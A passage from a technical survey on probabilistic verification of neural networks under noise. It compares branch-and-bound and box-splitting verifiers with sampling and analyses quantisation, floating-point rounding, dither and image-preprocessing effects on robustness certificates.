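| First ReLU | 10.5% | 32.7% |
| Second ReLU, where the first is active | 11% | 14% |
| Second ReLU, where the first is inactive | 11% | 11% |

Two splits certify η = 0.15, and three give the exact answer. Boxes can only approach that answer, because some always straddle the triangles' sloping edges.

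Boetius and colleagues considered this approach for PV, but noted that neuron splits create regions "that are expensive to integrate over". There is usually no simple formula for the probability of a region bounded by many slanted planes, as there is for a box.

BaB-prob accepts this cost. In deeper layers it faces a further difficulty, because earlier ReLUs bend the boundary between a neuron's active and inactive inputs. The method therefore encloses each neuron's input, like the margin, between two linear functions. For the lower bound on a branch's safe probability, it counts only the noise for which

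- the lower function of the margin is positive,
- the lower function of every neuron assumed active is at least zero, and
- the upper function of every neuron assumed inactive is negative.

Swapping the lower and upper functions gives the upper bound. The branches do not overlap, so BaB-prob adds their bounds. It stops with a certificate when the total lower bound reaches 1 − η, and it rejects the certificate when the total upper bound falls below 1 − η. Otherwise it splits the branch with the largest gap between its bounds.

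The procedure always ends because the network has finitely many neurons. Once a branch has no undecided neurons, the network is linear there and the two bounds are equal. If every branch reaches this state, the total bounds are equal too, so the procedure can answer the question even if the failure probability is exactly η.

*BaB-prob* describes itself as the first probabilistic verifier to split on neurons, but *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) already contained a sound and complete algorithm of this kind for uniform noise. That algorithm estimates the volumes of the regions by sampling. Its extended version, *PREMAP* (2024), recommends input splitting for problems with few inputs and neuron splitting for problems with many. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extended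 the method to convolutional networks and non-uniform noise.

### Which neuron to split

The order of the splits can determine whether the method finishes in time, though it does not affect the final answer. BaB-prob uses a neuron's "uncertainty level", the probability that its lower and upper functions have different signs, to measure how well it can describe a split on that neuron. When this probability is high, the two new branches have imprecise boundaries, and their lower and upper bounds stay far apart.

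One version of the method, BaB-prob-ordered, starts at the first layer and splits all the undecided neurons in each layer before moving to the next. Every neuron it splits has an uncertainty level of zero, because no approximated ReLU comes before it. The other version, BaB+BaBSR-prob, ranks the neurons by an estimate of how much splitting each one would raise the lower bound on the margin. It then splits the highest-ranked neuron with an uncertainty level of at most 0.01.

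The ordered version usually needs fewer splits than the ranking on fully connected networks, but the ranking needs up to a hundred times fewer on convolutional networks. Their layers can have tens of thousands of neurons, so working through the first layer in order can waste many splits on neurons that hardly affect the margin.

### Results with Gaussian noise

*BaB-prob* compares both versions with PV and PROVEN. Wang and Tsiotras, who developed BaB-prob, reimplemented PROVEN because its code was not public. The noise is Gaussian, the required probability is 0.95 (η = 0.05), and each question has a 120-second time limit. Each MNIST and CIFAR-10 network gets 30 images, with one random rival class per image. The other rows are benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition, VNN-COMP.

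| Networks | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, ordered | BaB-prob, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control tasks (cersyve) | 2–5 | 0% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% | 48% |
| Text classifiers (safenlp) | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99% | 99.8% |
| MNIST, 6 layers × 256 | 784 | 23% | 23% | 100% | 87% |
| MNIST, 10 layers × 1,024 | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers × 1,024 | 3,072 | 50% | 43% | 100% | 83% |
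| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 13% | 33% |

The percentages for PV and BaB-prob count all questions that were answered, whether yes or no, so a score of 100% does not mean that the network withstood the noise on every image.

The number of inputs explains most of PV's results. If a hidden unit gives all its inputs equal weight, halving the range of one input narrows the unit's range by 10% when there are five inputs, but by only 0.06% when there are 784. With 784 inputs, PV would need an enormous number of cuts to tighten the bounds.

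PV's running times confirm this. On the six-layer MNIST network, PV averaged 92.01 seconds per question. The 23 questions that reached the time limit account for 92.00 seconds of that average, so PV must have answered the other seven almost immediately. It probably settled them with its first bounds on the whole region, which amounts to a worst-case certificate. The times for all the other MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks follow the same pattern, so splitting appears not to have helped PV on images. Splitting did help on ACAS Xu, where PV spent about 6.5 seconds on each question it answered.

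How well BaB-prob performs depends more on the number of undecided neurons than on the number of inputs. On fully connected networks with ten layers of 1,024 neurons, it solved every verification problem for CIFAR-10 but only 57% of those for MNIST, although CIFAR-10 images have four times as many inputs. The noise region for CIFAR-10 had half the radius, which probably left fewer neurons undecided. The number of regions needed can grow quickly with the radius. In *PREMAP*, covering the target share of the safe inputs for an MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons took 2 regions at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.06, 40 at 0.07 and 563 at 0.09.

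The ACAS Xu networks have only 300 neurons, but the benchmark's questions cover wide input ranges, so many of those neurons are likely to be undecided. Splitting the ranges of five inputs is then easier than deciding all those neurons. The control tasks also have at most five inputs, but BaB-prob answered all of their questions and PV did not, so having few inputs does not always favour splitting the input into boxes.

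With m undecided neurons, BaB-prob may need up to 2^m branches. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, for worst-case verification, small random changes to the weights do not remove the difficulty, assuming that randomised algorithms cannot solve every NP problem in polynomial time. Under this assumption, no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time for every starting network, even after Gaussian noise has changed all the weights. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer.

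### A complete method with a sampling error

The completeness proof assumes that BaB-prob uses the exact probability of each branch. With Gaussian noise, the probability of one linear condition has a simple formula, but the probability of a branch with dozens of conditions is a high-dimensional integral that is hard to compute. In the experiments, BaB-prob therefore estimated each branch probability from 100,000 random samples, so its answers have a sampling error δ, like those of the methods that test the network directly.

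*BaB-prob* calculates δ with Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the variance of the estimates. More than 99.5% of the answers had a calculated δ below 0.0001. When δ was larger, the program continued until δ fell below 0.0001 or time ran out. Answers with a larger δ at the time limit still counted as successes.

Splitting can increase this error because each branch has its own samples, and the errors add up. Suppose the estimated safe probability is 0.96 and the requirement is 0.95. With a single branch, δ is negligible. If the same probability is spread over many small branches, the formula gives δ of about 0.006. The calculation also uses estimated branch probabilities in place of the true ones, and repeated checking raises the chance of accepting a false answer. The reported δ is therefore an approximation, not a strict bound.

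The verifier assumes that the noise stays inside a region that contains 99.7% of the Gaussian distribution, so a proof of 95% safety inside the region guarantees only about 94.7% safety for the full distribution.

### Choosing better cuts

The probabilistic hulls of Li and colleagues are boxes like PV's, so their probabilities are exact. PV cuts each box at its midpoint, while Li and colleagues choose where to cut by using random samples to look for the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs.

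Their algorithm takes the undecided box with the largest probability and samples points in it, some from the noise distribution and some uniformly. If it finds both safe and unsafe points, it draws more and tends to discard those whose outputs are far from the boundary. It then fits a regression tree, which predicts a value by comparing single inputs to a series of thresholds. Each threshold is a cut, and each leaf is a new box. Linear bound propagation checks the new boxes, so the proof remains valid even though an unlucky sample can lead to poor cuts.

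In the example with two ReLUs, a tree might place its first cut close to n₁ = 0.8. A cut at exactly 0.8 immediately proves that the failure probability is at least 10%. Repeated halving needs boxes of side 1/16 to prove this.

Li and colleagues compared the hulls with ProbStar, a verifier for ReLU networks, and with halving the longest side. The table gives the range of probability left undecided under Gaussian noise.

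| Task | Inputs | Hulls | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 ACAS Xu networks | 5 | 1.5–7.6% | ProbStar: 4.6–12.0% |
| 9 tanh networks trained to imitate them | 5 | 1.4–7.8% | Halving: 1.6–23.2% |
| Rocket landing controller, 4 questions | 9 | 7.9–65% | ProbStar: 36–83% |

The hulls were also faster than ProbStar in every case. But the remaining gaps are wide, partly because the experiments used a looser stopping rule than the theorem. The algorithm stopped when no undecided box had a probability above a set limit, even if the boxes together still had a large probability. With a limit of 0.00001 per box, an undecided total of 7.6% means that more than 7,600 boxes remained. For one rocket question, the proven bounds on the probability of safety are 65 percentage points apart.

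Plain halving timed out after two hours on all nine original ACAS Xu networks. PV chooses its cuts more carefully, so this result doesn't show that hulls are better than PV. In its own test, PV narrowed the range to less than 0.7 percentage points within an hour on each of three networks, but that test used uniform inputs and different networks.

### When a proof is worth the computation

Plain sampling would settle many of these questions with far less computation. For η = 0.05 and δ = 0.0001, it certifies an image after 180 noisy inputs without a failure. BaB-prob draws 100,000 samples for each branch probability and still has a sampling error. It does not run the network on those samples, but the extra computation has no clear benefit for image networks at this η.

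PV's bounds have the advantage of no sampling error, but sampling can also bound a probability from both sides, and it does so more tightly for the same effort. With 100,000 draws, an estimate for ACAS Xu network 4,3 would fall within about 0.12 percentage points of the true 1.43% in 999 out of 1,000 attempts. PV's range was still 0.63 percentage points wide after an hour.

The gap between the methods grows with the required accuracy. Halving the side length of the boxes roughly halves the undecided probability, but with d inputs, covering the boundary then takes about 2^(d−1) times as many boxes. When d = 5, ten times the accuracy therefore takes 10,000 times as many boxes, whereas sampling needs only 100 times as many draws. PV's results on network 4,3 match this estimate, since 360 times the running time narrowed the range by a factor of 4.4, close to the fourth root of 360. On the other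 two networks, the range narrowed faster, by factors of 5.4 and 16.

A proof is more attractive than sampling when η is very small and the network has only a few inputs. Certifying η = 10⁻⁹ takes billions of plain samples, even if the network is safe almost everywhere. PV can instead prove large boxes safe in one step, and it finishes quickly if the boundary lies far in the tails of the noise. A boundary that passes through more probable inputs would require a huge number of boxes, however, and none of the experiments tested such a small η.

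The boxes also remain valid when the noise model changes. Whether a box is safe depends only on the network, and the distribution only determines the box's probability. An engineer who measures the noise again can recompute the bounds from the stored boxes without rerunning the verifier, but a test based on random samples has to be repeated.

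## Quantisation and rounding error

Of the three noise sources that Weng and colleagues named, engineers know the size of quantisation error best. Rounding to the nearest of a set of equally spaced levels never moves a value by more than half the spacing. A probabilistic certificate depends on how the error is distributed within that range, which is less certain.

### Rounding the pixels

The 256 levels of an 8-bit pixel are 1/255 apart on a brightness scale of length 1, so rounding changes a value by at most 1/510, or 0.00196. PROVEN's image networks use such a scale, from −0.5 to 0.5, so this bound can be compared directly with the certified radii. For the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average radius was 0.00189 for the worst-case certificate, which is too small to cover 8-bit rounding, and 0.00209 for PROVEN with η = 0.0001, which is large enough.

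These averages come from ten images, so the comparison is only illustrative. When Weng and colleagues repeated the measurement with 100 images at a time, the averages fell to 0.00174 and 0.00193, too small for either method to cover the rounding error.

Removing one bit roughly doubles the rounding error. Four bits give 16 levels and a largest error of 1/30, or about 0.033. The table shows the fewest bits per value for which the average radius exceeds the rounding error, using the 100-image averages for ReLU networks.

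| Network | Worst-case ε | PROVEN ε, η = 0.0001 | Bits needed, worst case | Bits needed, PROVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | 0.0258 | 0.0373 | 5 | 4 |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | 0.0100 | 0.0133 | 6 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 | 0.0022 | 0.0026 | 8 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024 | 0.0017 | 0.0019 | 9 | 9 |

PROVEN saves one bit for only one of the four networks. It increases the radius by 11% to 45% here, but a saving of one bit is guaranteed only if the radius at least doubles. Many individual images have radii below the average, and each radius covers only one rival class.

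The comparison also treats rounding as random, although rounding a given image always produces the same result. An engineer who has the exact image can round it, run the network once and see whether the prediction changes.

When a camera stores an image in 8 bits, each original pixel value lies within half a step of the stored one. If all originals in that range are about equally likely, independently for each pixel, then a probabilistic certificate computed at the stored image guarantees that at least a share 1 − η of the possible unrounded images would receive the same prediction. Rounding is unusual in this respect, because a certificate computed at a noisy image normally does not cover the noise already in it.

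### When rounding error behaves like uniform noise

Engineers usually model quantisation error as independent noise, uniform between −q/2 and q/2, where q is the step between levels. This noise has variance q²/12. The model goes back to Bennett's *Spectra of Quantized Signals* (1948). In the 1950s, Bernard Widrow worked out the conditions under which it is accurate. *Statistical Theory of Quantization* (Widrow, Kollár and Liu, 1996) surveys the theory.

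The rounding error depends only on where a value falls between two levels. Cutting the input's probability density into strips of width q, the spacing between levels, then overlaying and adding them gives the error's distribution. If the density is smooth and spans several strips, rising slopes in some strips offset falling slopes in others, and the sum is nearly flat. It is exactly flat only when the density has no ripple that repeats a whole number of times per step, which means that its Fourier transform is zero at every nonzero multiple of 2π/q.

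No real signal meets this condition exactly, but a Gaussian signal comes close. If its standard deviation equals one step, the density of the error differs from a uniform density by about five parts in a billion. The difference grows to 1.4% at half a step and about 60% at a quarter.

Probabilistic certificates also rely on the errors in different pixels being independent. This can fail for neighbouring pixels, which tend to have similar values. Two pixels that differ by much less than a step usually round to the same level, so their errors are nearly equal. For Gaussian inputs with a standard deviation of one step, an input correlation of 0.9 gives an error correlation of only about 0.01, but an input correlation of 0.99 gives 0.44. (Widrow and colleagues give 1% for an input correlation of 0.99, but the Gaussian formula yields that value at 0.9.)

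In the extreme case of a flat patch, every pixel has the same rounding error. If every pixel in a grey picture has a true brightness of 100.4 levels, rounding darkens each one by 0.4 levels. This changes the score of the linear digit classifier with 784 equal weights by 314q, whereas independent uniform errors typically change it by about 8q. Flatness can also make the error smaller than the independent uniform model predicts. The black and white pixels of a digit image lie exactly on the 4-bit levels, so rounding to 4 bits does not change them.

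Lipshitz, Wannamaker and Vanderkooy (1992) write in *Quantization and Dither*, a survey for audio engineers, that the uniform model "fails catastrophically" for small or simple signals. When they simulated a pure tone spanning four quantisation steps, the error contained sharp peaks at multiples of the tone's frequency rather than a faint, steady hiss. In an image, coarse quantisation turns a smooth gradient into visible bands, and the error rises and falls with the bands.

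Smoother signals need finer quantisation steps before the rounding error resembles white noise. *A Scaling Law for Bandwidth Under Quantization* (2026) reports that pink noise, which has a good deal of energy at high frequencies, needs at least 4 bits. Brownian motion, which varies more smoothly, needs 7, and a signal with an even steeper spectrum needs 10.

### Dither

Adding a little noise before rounding can make the uniform model exact. In subtractive dither, the sender draws a random number v, uniform over one step, and rounds x + v instead of x. The receiver then subtracts v. For any x, the sum x + v is equally likely to fall anywhere between two levels, so the remaining error is exactly uniform and independent of x. If the draws for different pixels are independent, so are the errors.

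These errors are symmetric, independent and at most q/2 in magnitude, as PROVEN's theorem for bounded noise requires. The theorem therefore applies to every image, including flat ones, and its probability is over draws of the dither.

Lawrence Roberts used subtractive dither for coding pictures in the early 1960s. The receiver needs to know the dither v, so both ends generate the same pseudorandom numbers, as *The Application of Dither to the Quantization of Speech Signals* describes. Lipshitz and colleagues note that any editing between the two ends must also be applied to the dither, which makes the method hard to use in audio production. Resizing an image before classifying it would cause the same problem.

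If the receiver does not subtract v, the total error cannot be independent of the input. It still averages zero for every input, because a value 30% of the way from one level to the next rounds up 30% of the time. But the error can now be almost a full step, so the ball for linear bound propagation must be twice as large, a loss of about one bit in the table above. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound as before, because the interval that contains each error still has width q.

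Sensor noise can act as natural dither. If a pixel's brightness has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at least half a rounding step before the camera rounds it, the rounding error is within 1.4% of uniform, even for a flat scene.

### Quantised weights

Engineers also round a network's weights to save memory and energy. Each weight then has a fixed error, so they can run a verifier on the rounded network and measure the lost accuracy on a test set. Knowing that 99.9% of random roundings would have been harmless adds nothing once they have chosen and tested one rounding.

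A distribution helps before that choice, for example when a chip designer must fix the number of bits for networks that nobody has trained yet. For a linear classifier, the calculation is the same as for noisy inputs with the roles of w and x exchanged. If the weight errors are independent, symmetric and at most q/2, the probability that they change the prediction for an input x is at most

exp(−2m² / (q²‖x‖₂²)),

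where m is again the margin. An input with a small norm is therefore less sensitive to rounded weights.

Even this model may not describe the final network, since engineers do not have to round each weight to the nearest level. AdaRound, for example, rounds each weight up or down to limit how much rounding degrades the network's output, so the errors depend on one another by design.

### Rounding inside the network

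A network also makes rounding errors as it runs. Each multiplication or addition returns the exact result times 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most the unit roundoff u. For ordinary 32-bit numbers, u is 6 × 10⁻⁸, and for 16-bit half precision it is 0.00049.

A neuron with n inputs adds up n products aᵢbᵢ, and each product goes through at most n roundings. In the worst case, all the errors push in the same direction. The error of the sum is then at most

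nu/(1 − nu) × (|a₁b₁| + … + |aₙbₙ|),

provided that nu is less than 1. If the errors are independent and have mean zero, they mostly cancel, like the pixel noise in the linear classifier. Numerical analysts had long replaced n by √n as a rule of thumb, and Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, turned it into a theorem. They take the logarithm of the product (1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)…(1 + δₙ), which makes it a sum, and apply Hoeffding's inequality. The factor in front of the absolute values becomes approximately λ√n u, and the bound fails with probability at most about 2n exp(−λ²/2). The number λ sets the trade-off between a tight bound and a reliable one.

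In some layers of DistilGPT-2, a small language model, each neuron adds up 3,072 products. The table gives the bounds for one such sum as a percentage of |a₁b₁| + … + |aₙbₙ|. With λ = 5.6, the probabilistic bound holds with probability 99.9%.

| Arithmetic | Worst-case bound | Probabilistic bound |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.018% | 0.0018% |
| 16-bit half precision | 348% | 16% |

In half precision, the product nu is 1.5 and the simple worst-case formula does not apply, so the table uses (1 + u)ⁿ − 1. The resulting bound of 348% is useless, and even 16% is a large error. Most specialised hardware therefore multiplies in low precision but keeps the running sum in higher precision.

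The true error is usually smaller than either bound. In Higham and Mary's half-precision experiments with random numbers between 0 and 1, the error was about 1% for vectors of length 1,000 or more, where the worst-case bound could not guarantee even one correct digit. In single precision, a bound with λ = 1 held in all but one of 5,000 runs, although the theorem requires λ to be about 6 for the bound to hold with high probability.

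The √n bound fails in at least two cases. When all the products are equal, successive additions make the same error until the sum passes the next power of two, so the errors are not independent. A very long sum of positive terms eventually becomes so large that each new term is rounded away, and the errors no longer have mean zero.

Adding 3,072 ones in half precision shows both problems. Above 2,048, half precision can represent only even numbers. The exact result of 2,048 + 1 is halfway between two of them, and the standard rule for ties rounds it back to 2,048, so the sum stays there however many ones follow. The final error is 33%, twice the probabilistic bound in the table. Equal terms cause trouble here for the same reason that flat images do in pixel rounding.

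### Stochastic rounding

Hardware can avoid this by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average error zero. This is the same procedure as dither without subtraction. Connolly, Higham and Mary proved in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis* that each error then has mean zero whatever the earlier errors were, so the analysis no longer has to assume it. In the example, each 1 added after the sum reaches 2,048 raises it by either 0 or 2, with equal probability. The final sum averages exactly 3,072, with a standard deviation of 32, or about 1% of the average.

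Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro (2026), in *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference*, applied this kind of analysis to DistilGPT-2. They used Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only the variance, because Hoeffding-type bounds for dependent errors become very large at low precision. They bounded the total squared error of a layer's 768 outputs at once, since applying the inequality to each output separately would have made the bound 28 times larger. For 3,072 products at half precision, their error bound is 24% with probability 95%, compared with a worst-case bound of 348%. As the precision increases, the worst-case bound settles at about 6 times theirs.

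The experiments measured perplexity, which rises as a language model gets worse at predicting the next word. When numbers in the feedforward layers had only 6 significant bits, ordinary rounding multiplied perplexity by 2.21 and stochastic rounding multiplied it by 1.15. In the final layer, which scores each possible next word, ordinary rounding did better than stochastic rounding.

They attribute the difference to how the errors affect those scores. Stochastic errors in the feedforward layers mostly raise or lower all the scores together, which does not change the predicted probabilities, just as it would not change a classifier's margins. In the final layer, the random errors differ from word to word, and the extra variance makes the model's predictions worse. This result qualifies a 2023 argument by Chmiel and colleagues against using stochastic rounding when running a trained network.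 They argued that its main advantage disappears at the first nonlinear layer, because errors that average zero before such a layer generally do not average zero after it.

These bounds cover one layer at a time, so the same nonlinearity prevents them from certifying a prediction. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (El arar, Filip and colleagues, 2025) follows the error through a whole network, using the worst-case factor nu. Each neuron multiplies the relative error by a condition number, which is large when big positive and negative terms nearly cancel. The largest condition numbers of successive layers multiply, and *LAMP* (2026) notes that worst-case bounds of this kind grow exponentially with depth.

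El arar and colleagues use the analysis to save computation. Their algorithm runs each layer in 8-bit arithmetic, estimates the condition numbers from the result and recomputes only the sensitive neurons in 16-bit arithmetic. On digit and clothing images, this often gave better accuracy than using one precision throughout, for the same amount of computation. The algorithm does not give a guarantee, because the condition numbers are estimates.

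### Rounding errors that an attacker can exploit

The √n bounds assume that nobody chooses the errors. But under ordinary rounding, the input determines the errors, so anyone who controls the input has some control over them.

Rounding error matters for worst-case certificates because their proofs usually ignore it. In *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) showed that the computed radius can be slightly too large, so some inputs within it change the prediction. They found such inputs for linear classifiers and for a neural network certified by a leading verifier.

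Jin and colleagues propose rounded interval arithmetic to account for rounding error in the radius. The program stores a lower and an upper limit for every number, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up at each step. The exact value always lies between them, so the lower limit of the radius is safe to report. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius instead is not sound, because the size of the error depends on the number of inputs and operations.

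A probabilistic certificate is much less sensitive to such errors, because a randomly perturbed input rarely lands that close to the decision boundary. Suppose a linear classifier's margin is 3.72 standard deviations of the noise, which gives η = 0.0001. If rounding shifts the margin by a millionth of a standard deviation, η changes by about four parts in a million.

### Verifying the network that runs

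Interval arithmetic accounts for rounding in the verifier's own calculation, but the deployed network rounds too. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain the output that the deployed network computes. The deployed network's output can vary between machines, because the result of floating-point addition can depend on the order of the terms, and the hardware may choose that order.

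Szász and colleagues proved that interval analysis and its variants are sound in theory but not in practice. They also built networks whose behaviour depends on the order and precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. Such a network has to come from a malicious designer, so the result is little evidence of how often ordinary networks go wrong. It matters most to a buyer who receives both a network and its certificate from someone else.

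Errors also occur in less adversarial settings. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, cite a 2025 benchmark designed to expose floating-point problems, on which verifiers gave the wrong verdict 3% of the time. They also report that some results in the 2025 verification competition depended on the hardware.

One solution is to bound the deployed network's rounding error and require the certified margin to exceed it. The worst-case bound with factor n is the right one because it holds for every order of addition and every input. In 32-bit arithmetic, this bound is small for a single layer but can grow quickly with depth. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the problem for certificates based on Lipschitz constants.

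Networks that use only integers avoid rounding errors that depend on the order of addition. The product of two signed 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in size, so 3,072 such products add up to at most about 50 million. A 32-bit integer can hold values up to 2.1 billion, so the sum is exact in any order. The network still rounds when it scales the sum back to 8 bits, but by a fixed rule that a verifier can reproduce. QNNVerifier, for example, translates a network into program code and accounts for the limited word length when checking it.

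This exactness makes verification harder in theory. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in 2021 that verifying quantised networks bit by bit is PSPACE-hard. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones, such as verifying a ReLU network in exact arithmetic.

For random noise, sampling accounts for rounding error if an engineer runs the noisy copies on the deployed hardware, because the test then includes the rounded weights, the rounded sums and the order of addition. The certificate covers the network as it runs on that machine, so a change of chip or software library requires a new test.

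## Preprocessing: resizing, compression and geometric change

Before a classifier receives an image, software has usually decoded it from a compressed file, resized it and cropped it. Each step is deterministic, so the same program always produces the same pixels from the same file. The randomness comes from the settings, such as which decoder a phone uses, how strongly an app compresses the file, or the angle of the camera. Although only one or two numbers vary, they can change every pixel at once.

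### Small changes, large distances

A norm ball describes geometric changes badly. For example, a 28 × 28 image might have vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1). Moving the pattern one pixel to the right changes every pixel by 1, so the ℓ∞ distance is 1 and the ℓ2 distance is √784 = 28. No image is further from the original, so a ball around the original that contains the shifted image contains every image. A worst-case certificate for that ball would require the classifier to give all images the same label.

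The same problem arises with ordinary images. Shifting an image with a sharp edge between black and white changes some pixels by 1, so an ℓ∞ certificate needs a radius of at least 1 to cover the shift. But the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains the uniform grey image, so a classifier can have certificates at that radius for at most one class.

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) measured the ℓ2 distance between images and mildly changed versions of them, and how often the changes altered the prediction. They used four convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, with a new final layer for each data set, and 1,000 test images per run. The table gives these distances at the networks' 224 × 224 input size.

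| Change | CIFAR-10: distance | CIFAR-10: predictions changed | STL-10: distance | STL-10: predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 2° | 15.2 | 9.8% | 39.0 | 3.6% |
| Brightness × 1.1 | 19.1 | 2.8% | 18.0 | 0.9% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 9.3 | 21.7% | 8.5 | 5.1% |
| Slight blur | 5.5 | 9.1% | 5.3 | 2.2% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.01 | 2.6 | 6.1% | 2.6 | 1.8% |

Even the smallest of these distances is much larger than 0.5, the ℓ2 radius at which Cohen and colleagues certified about half of their ImageNet photographs. Distance also predicts harm poorly. On CIFAR-10, the brightness change moves images twice as far as JPEG compression but changes an eighth as many predictions.

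### How much preprocessing affects accuracy

*SysNoise* (2023) measures how a change of software after training affects image classifiers. The benchmark covers four image decoders and 11 resizing methods from two libraries, and tests more than 20 networks on ImageNet. Changing the resizing method lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, by 0.75 percentage points on average and 1.69 at worst. A tiny network for microcontrollers lost 4.0 points on average and 9.3 at worst.

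Resizing methods with the same name can differ between libraries. A ResNet-50 trained on images resized with the Pillow library's bilinear method had 76.6% accuracy when test images were resized the same way, 75.3% with OpenCV's bilinear method and 72.2% with Pillow's nearest-neighbour method. Training with a randomly chosen resizing method each time kept accuracy between 75.8% and 76.4% on all six methods tested. The share of predictions that change is at least as large as the drop in accuracy, because newly correct predictions offset newly wrong ones.

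Stronger image degradation doesn't always reduce performance more. In *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026), strong JPEG compression and loss of resolution lowered the average per-class score by only 1.3 to 2.7 points. *VisualDeltas* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model's accuracy stayed between 66.6% and 68.0% as image resolution fell from 100% to 40%, then dropped rapidly at lower resolutions. A certificate for such a model would depend mainly on whether the permitted range of resolutions extends below 40%.

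The steps also interact. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) measures detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random fake above a random real image. For fakes from one generator, one detector's AUROC was 0.91 with images resized to 512 pixels and 0.53, barely better than guessing, at their original size. JPEG compression slightly improved another detector's results with resizing but worsened them without it. A certificate for compression therefore holds only for the resizing method used in the test.

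Preprocessing errors do not always average out. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) found that squeezing ultrasound images into a square made a measuring network underestimate head size in every case, by 49 mm on average. Padding the images to keep their proportions reduced the average error to 17 mm. It is better to correct such an error than to model it as noise.

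### A known list of pipelines

If the engineer can list every pipeline, the right way to certify a prediction is to test them all. Four decoders and 11 resizing methods give 44 combinations, so 44 runs of the network show whether any of them changes the prediction for a given file. If none does, the prediction has a worst-case certificate for the list, with no sampling error. If two combinations change the prediction and 3% of devices use one or the other, then η is exactly 0.03. Testing each combination at 100 JPEG quality settings takes 4,400 runs, which is still fewer than many sampling certificates need.

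Shifts by whole pixels also form a finite list. There are 1,257 ways to move an image by at most 20 pixels in any direction, including not moving it. Shifts by fractions of a pixel do not form a finite list, because the software must interpolate new pixel values.

Kalita and Singh offer a guarantee that requires less computation for a fixed list of image changes. They prove that a change can alter the prediction only if the predicted class's margin over its closest rival is at most √2 times the Euclidean length of the resulting change in the scores. They calibrate a threshold on unlabelled images.

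1. Apply every change on the list to each calibration image and record √2 times the largest resulting change in the scores.
2. Sort the recorded values. With 1,000 images and a permitted error of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest.
3. Certify a new image if its margin exceeds the threshold.

On average, at most 5% of future images will then be both certified and vulnerable to a change on the list, if they come from the same source as the calibration images. The bound held in all 84 runs. It can't establish whether a particular image is vulnerable, but running the network on each changed copy can. For the six changes that Kalita and Singh used, this direct test requires running the network only seven times per image, so their method is useful mainly when even that is too slow.

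### A distribution over settings

Rotation angles and brightness shifts vary continuously, so no one can test them all. A probabilistic certificate is possible if their distribution is known, and *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) provides one that treats the network as a black box.

The method uses the class probabilities that the network outputs. Let d be half the gap between the two largest probabilities on the clean image, and let Z be the largest change in any class's probability after a random transformation. If Z < d, the leading class loses less than d and every rival gains less than d, so the prediction stays the same. The failure probability is therefore at most P[Z ≥ d], and for every t > 0,

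P[Z ≥ d] ≤ E[e^(tZ)] / e^(td).

This is the Chernoff–Cramér bound, which uses Markov's inequality in the same way as the first step of Hoeffding's proof. For a linear classifier, independence gave a formula for bounding the expectation. A network under random rotation has no such formula, so Pautov and colleagues estimate the expectation from samples.

1. Draw 200 random transformations and compute the average of e^(tZ), divided by e^(td), for 500 values of t. Keep the smallest result.
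2. Repeat this 30 times with new samples and keep the largest of the 30 results.
3. Divide by 0.9 as a safety margin. The certificate holds if the final number is below η.

The procedure takes 6,000 runs of the network per image. A sample average can be too low, which would make the certificate false, and the last two steps are there to prevent this. For a fixed t, Pautov and colleagues prove that the chance of ending up below the true bound is less than

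(1 + 2/C²)^(−30),

where C is the standard deviation of e^(tZ) divided by its mean. They assume that C is about 1, which makes this chance about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

### What the samples cannot show

The guarantee depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose that one rotation angle in 10,000 changes the prediction and that all other angles leave the probabilities almost unchanged. There is a 55% chance that all 6,000 samples miss the harmful angles. The estimate is then practically zero, and the method certifies η = 10⁻¹⁰, a million times below the true value. In this example C can reach about 100, and the theorem then permits an error 99% of the time. The theorem remains correct, but its condition fails in the cases where a certificate is most needed, and the failure cannot be detected from the samples.

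The algorithm also picks t after seeing the samples, while the theorem covers a value fixed in advance.

Pautov and colleagues report that their method certifies smaller failure probabilities than Clopper–Pearson intervals with the same number of samples, because it uses the size of each change as well as the number of failures. Without an assumption about those sizes, 6,000 draws with no failure certify only a failure probability of η = 0.0035, at a sampling error δ of one in a billion. The further reduction to 10⁻¹⁰ depends on C.

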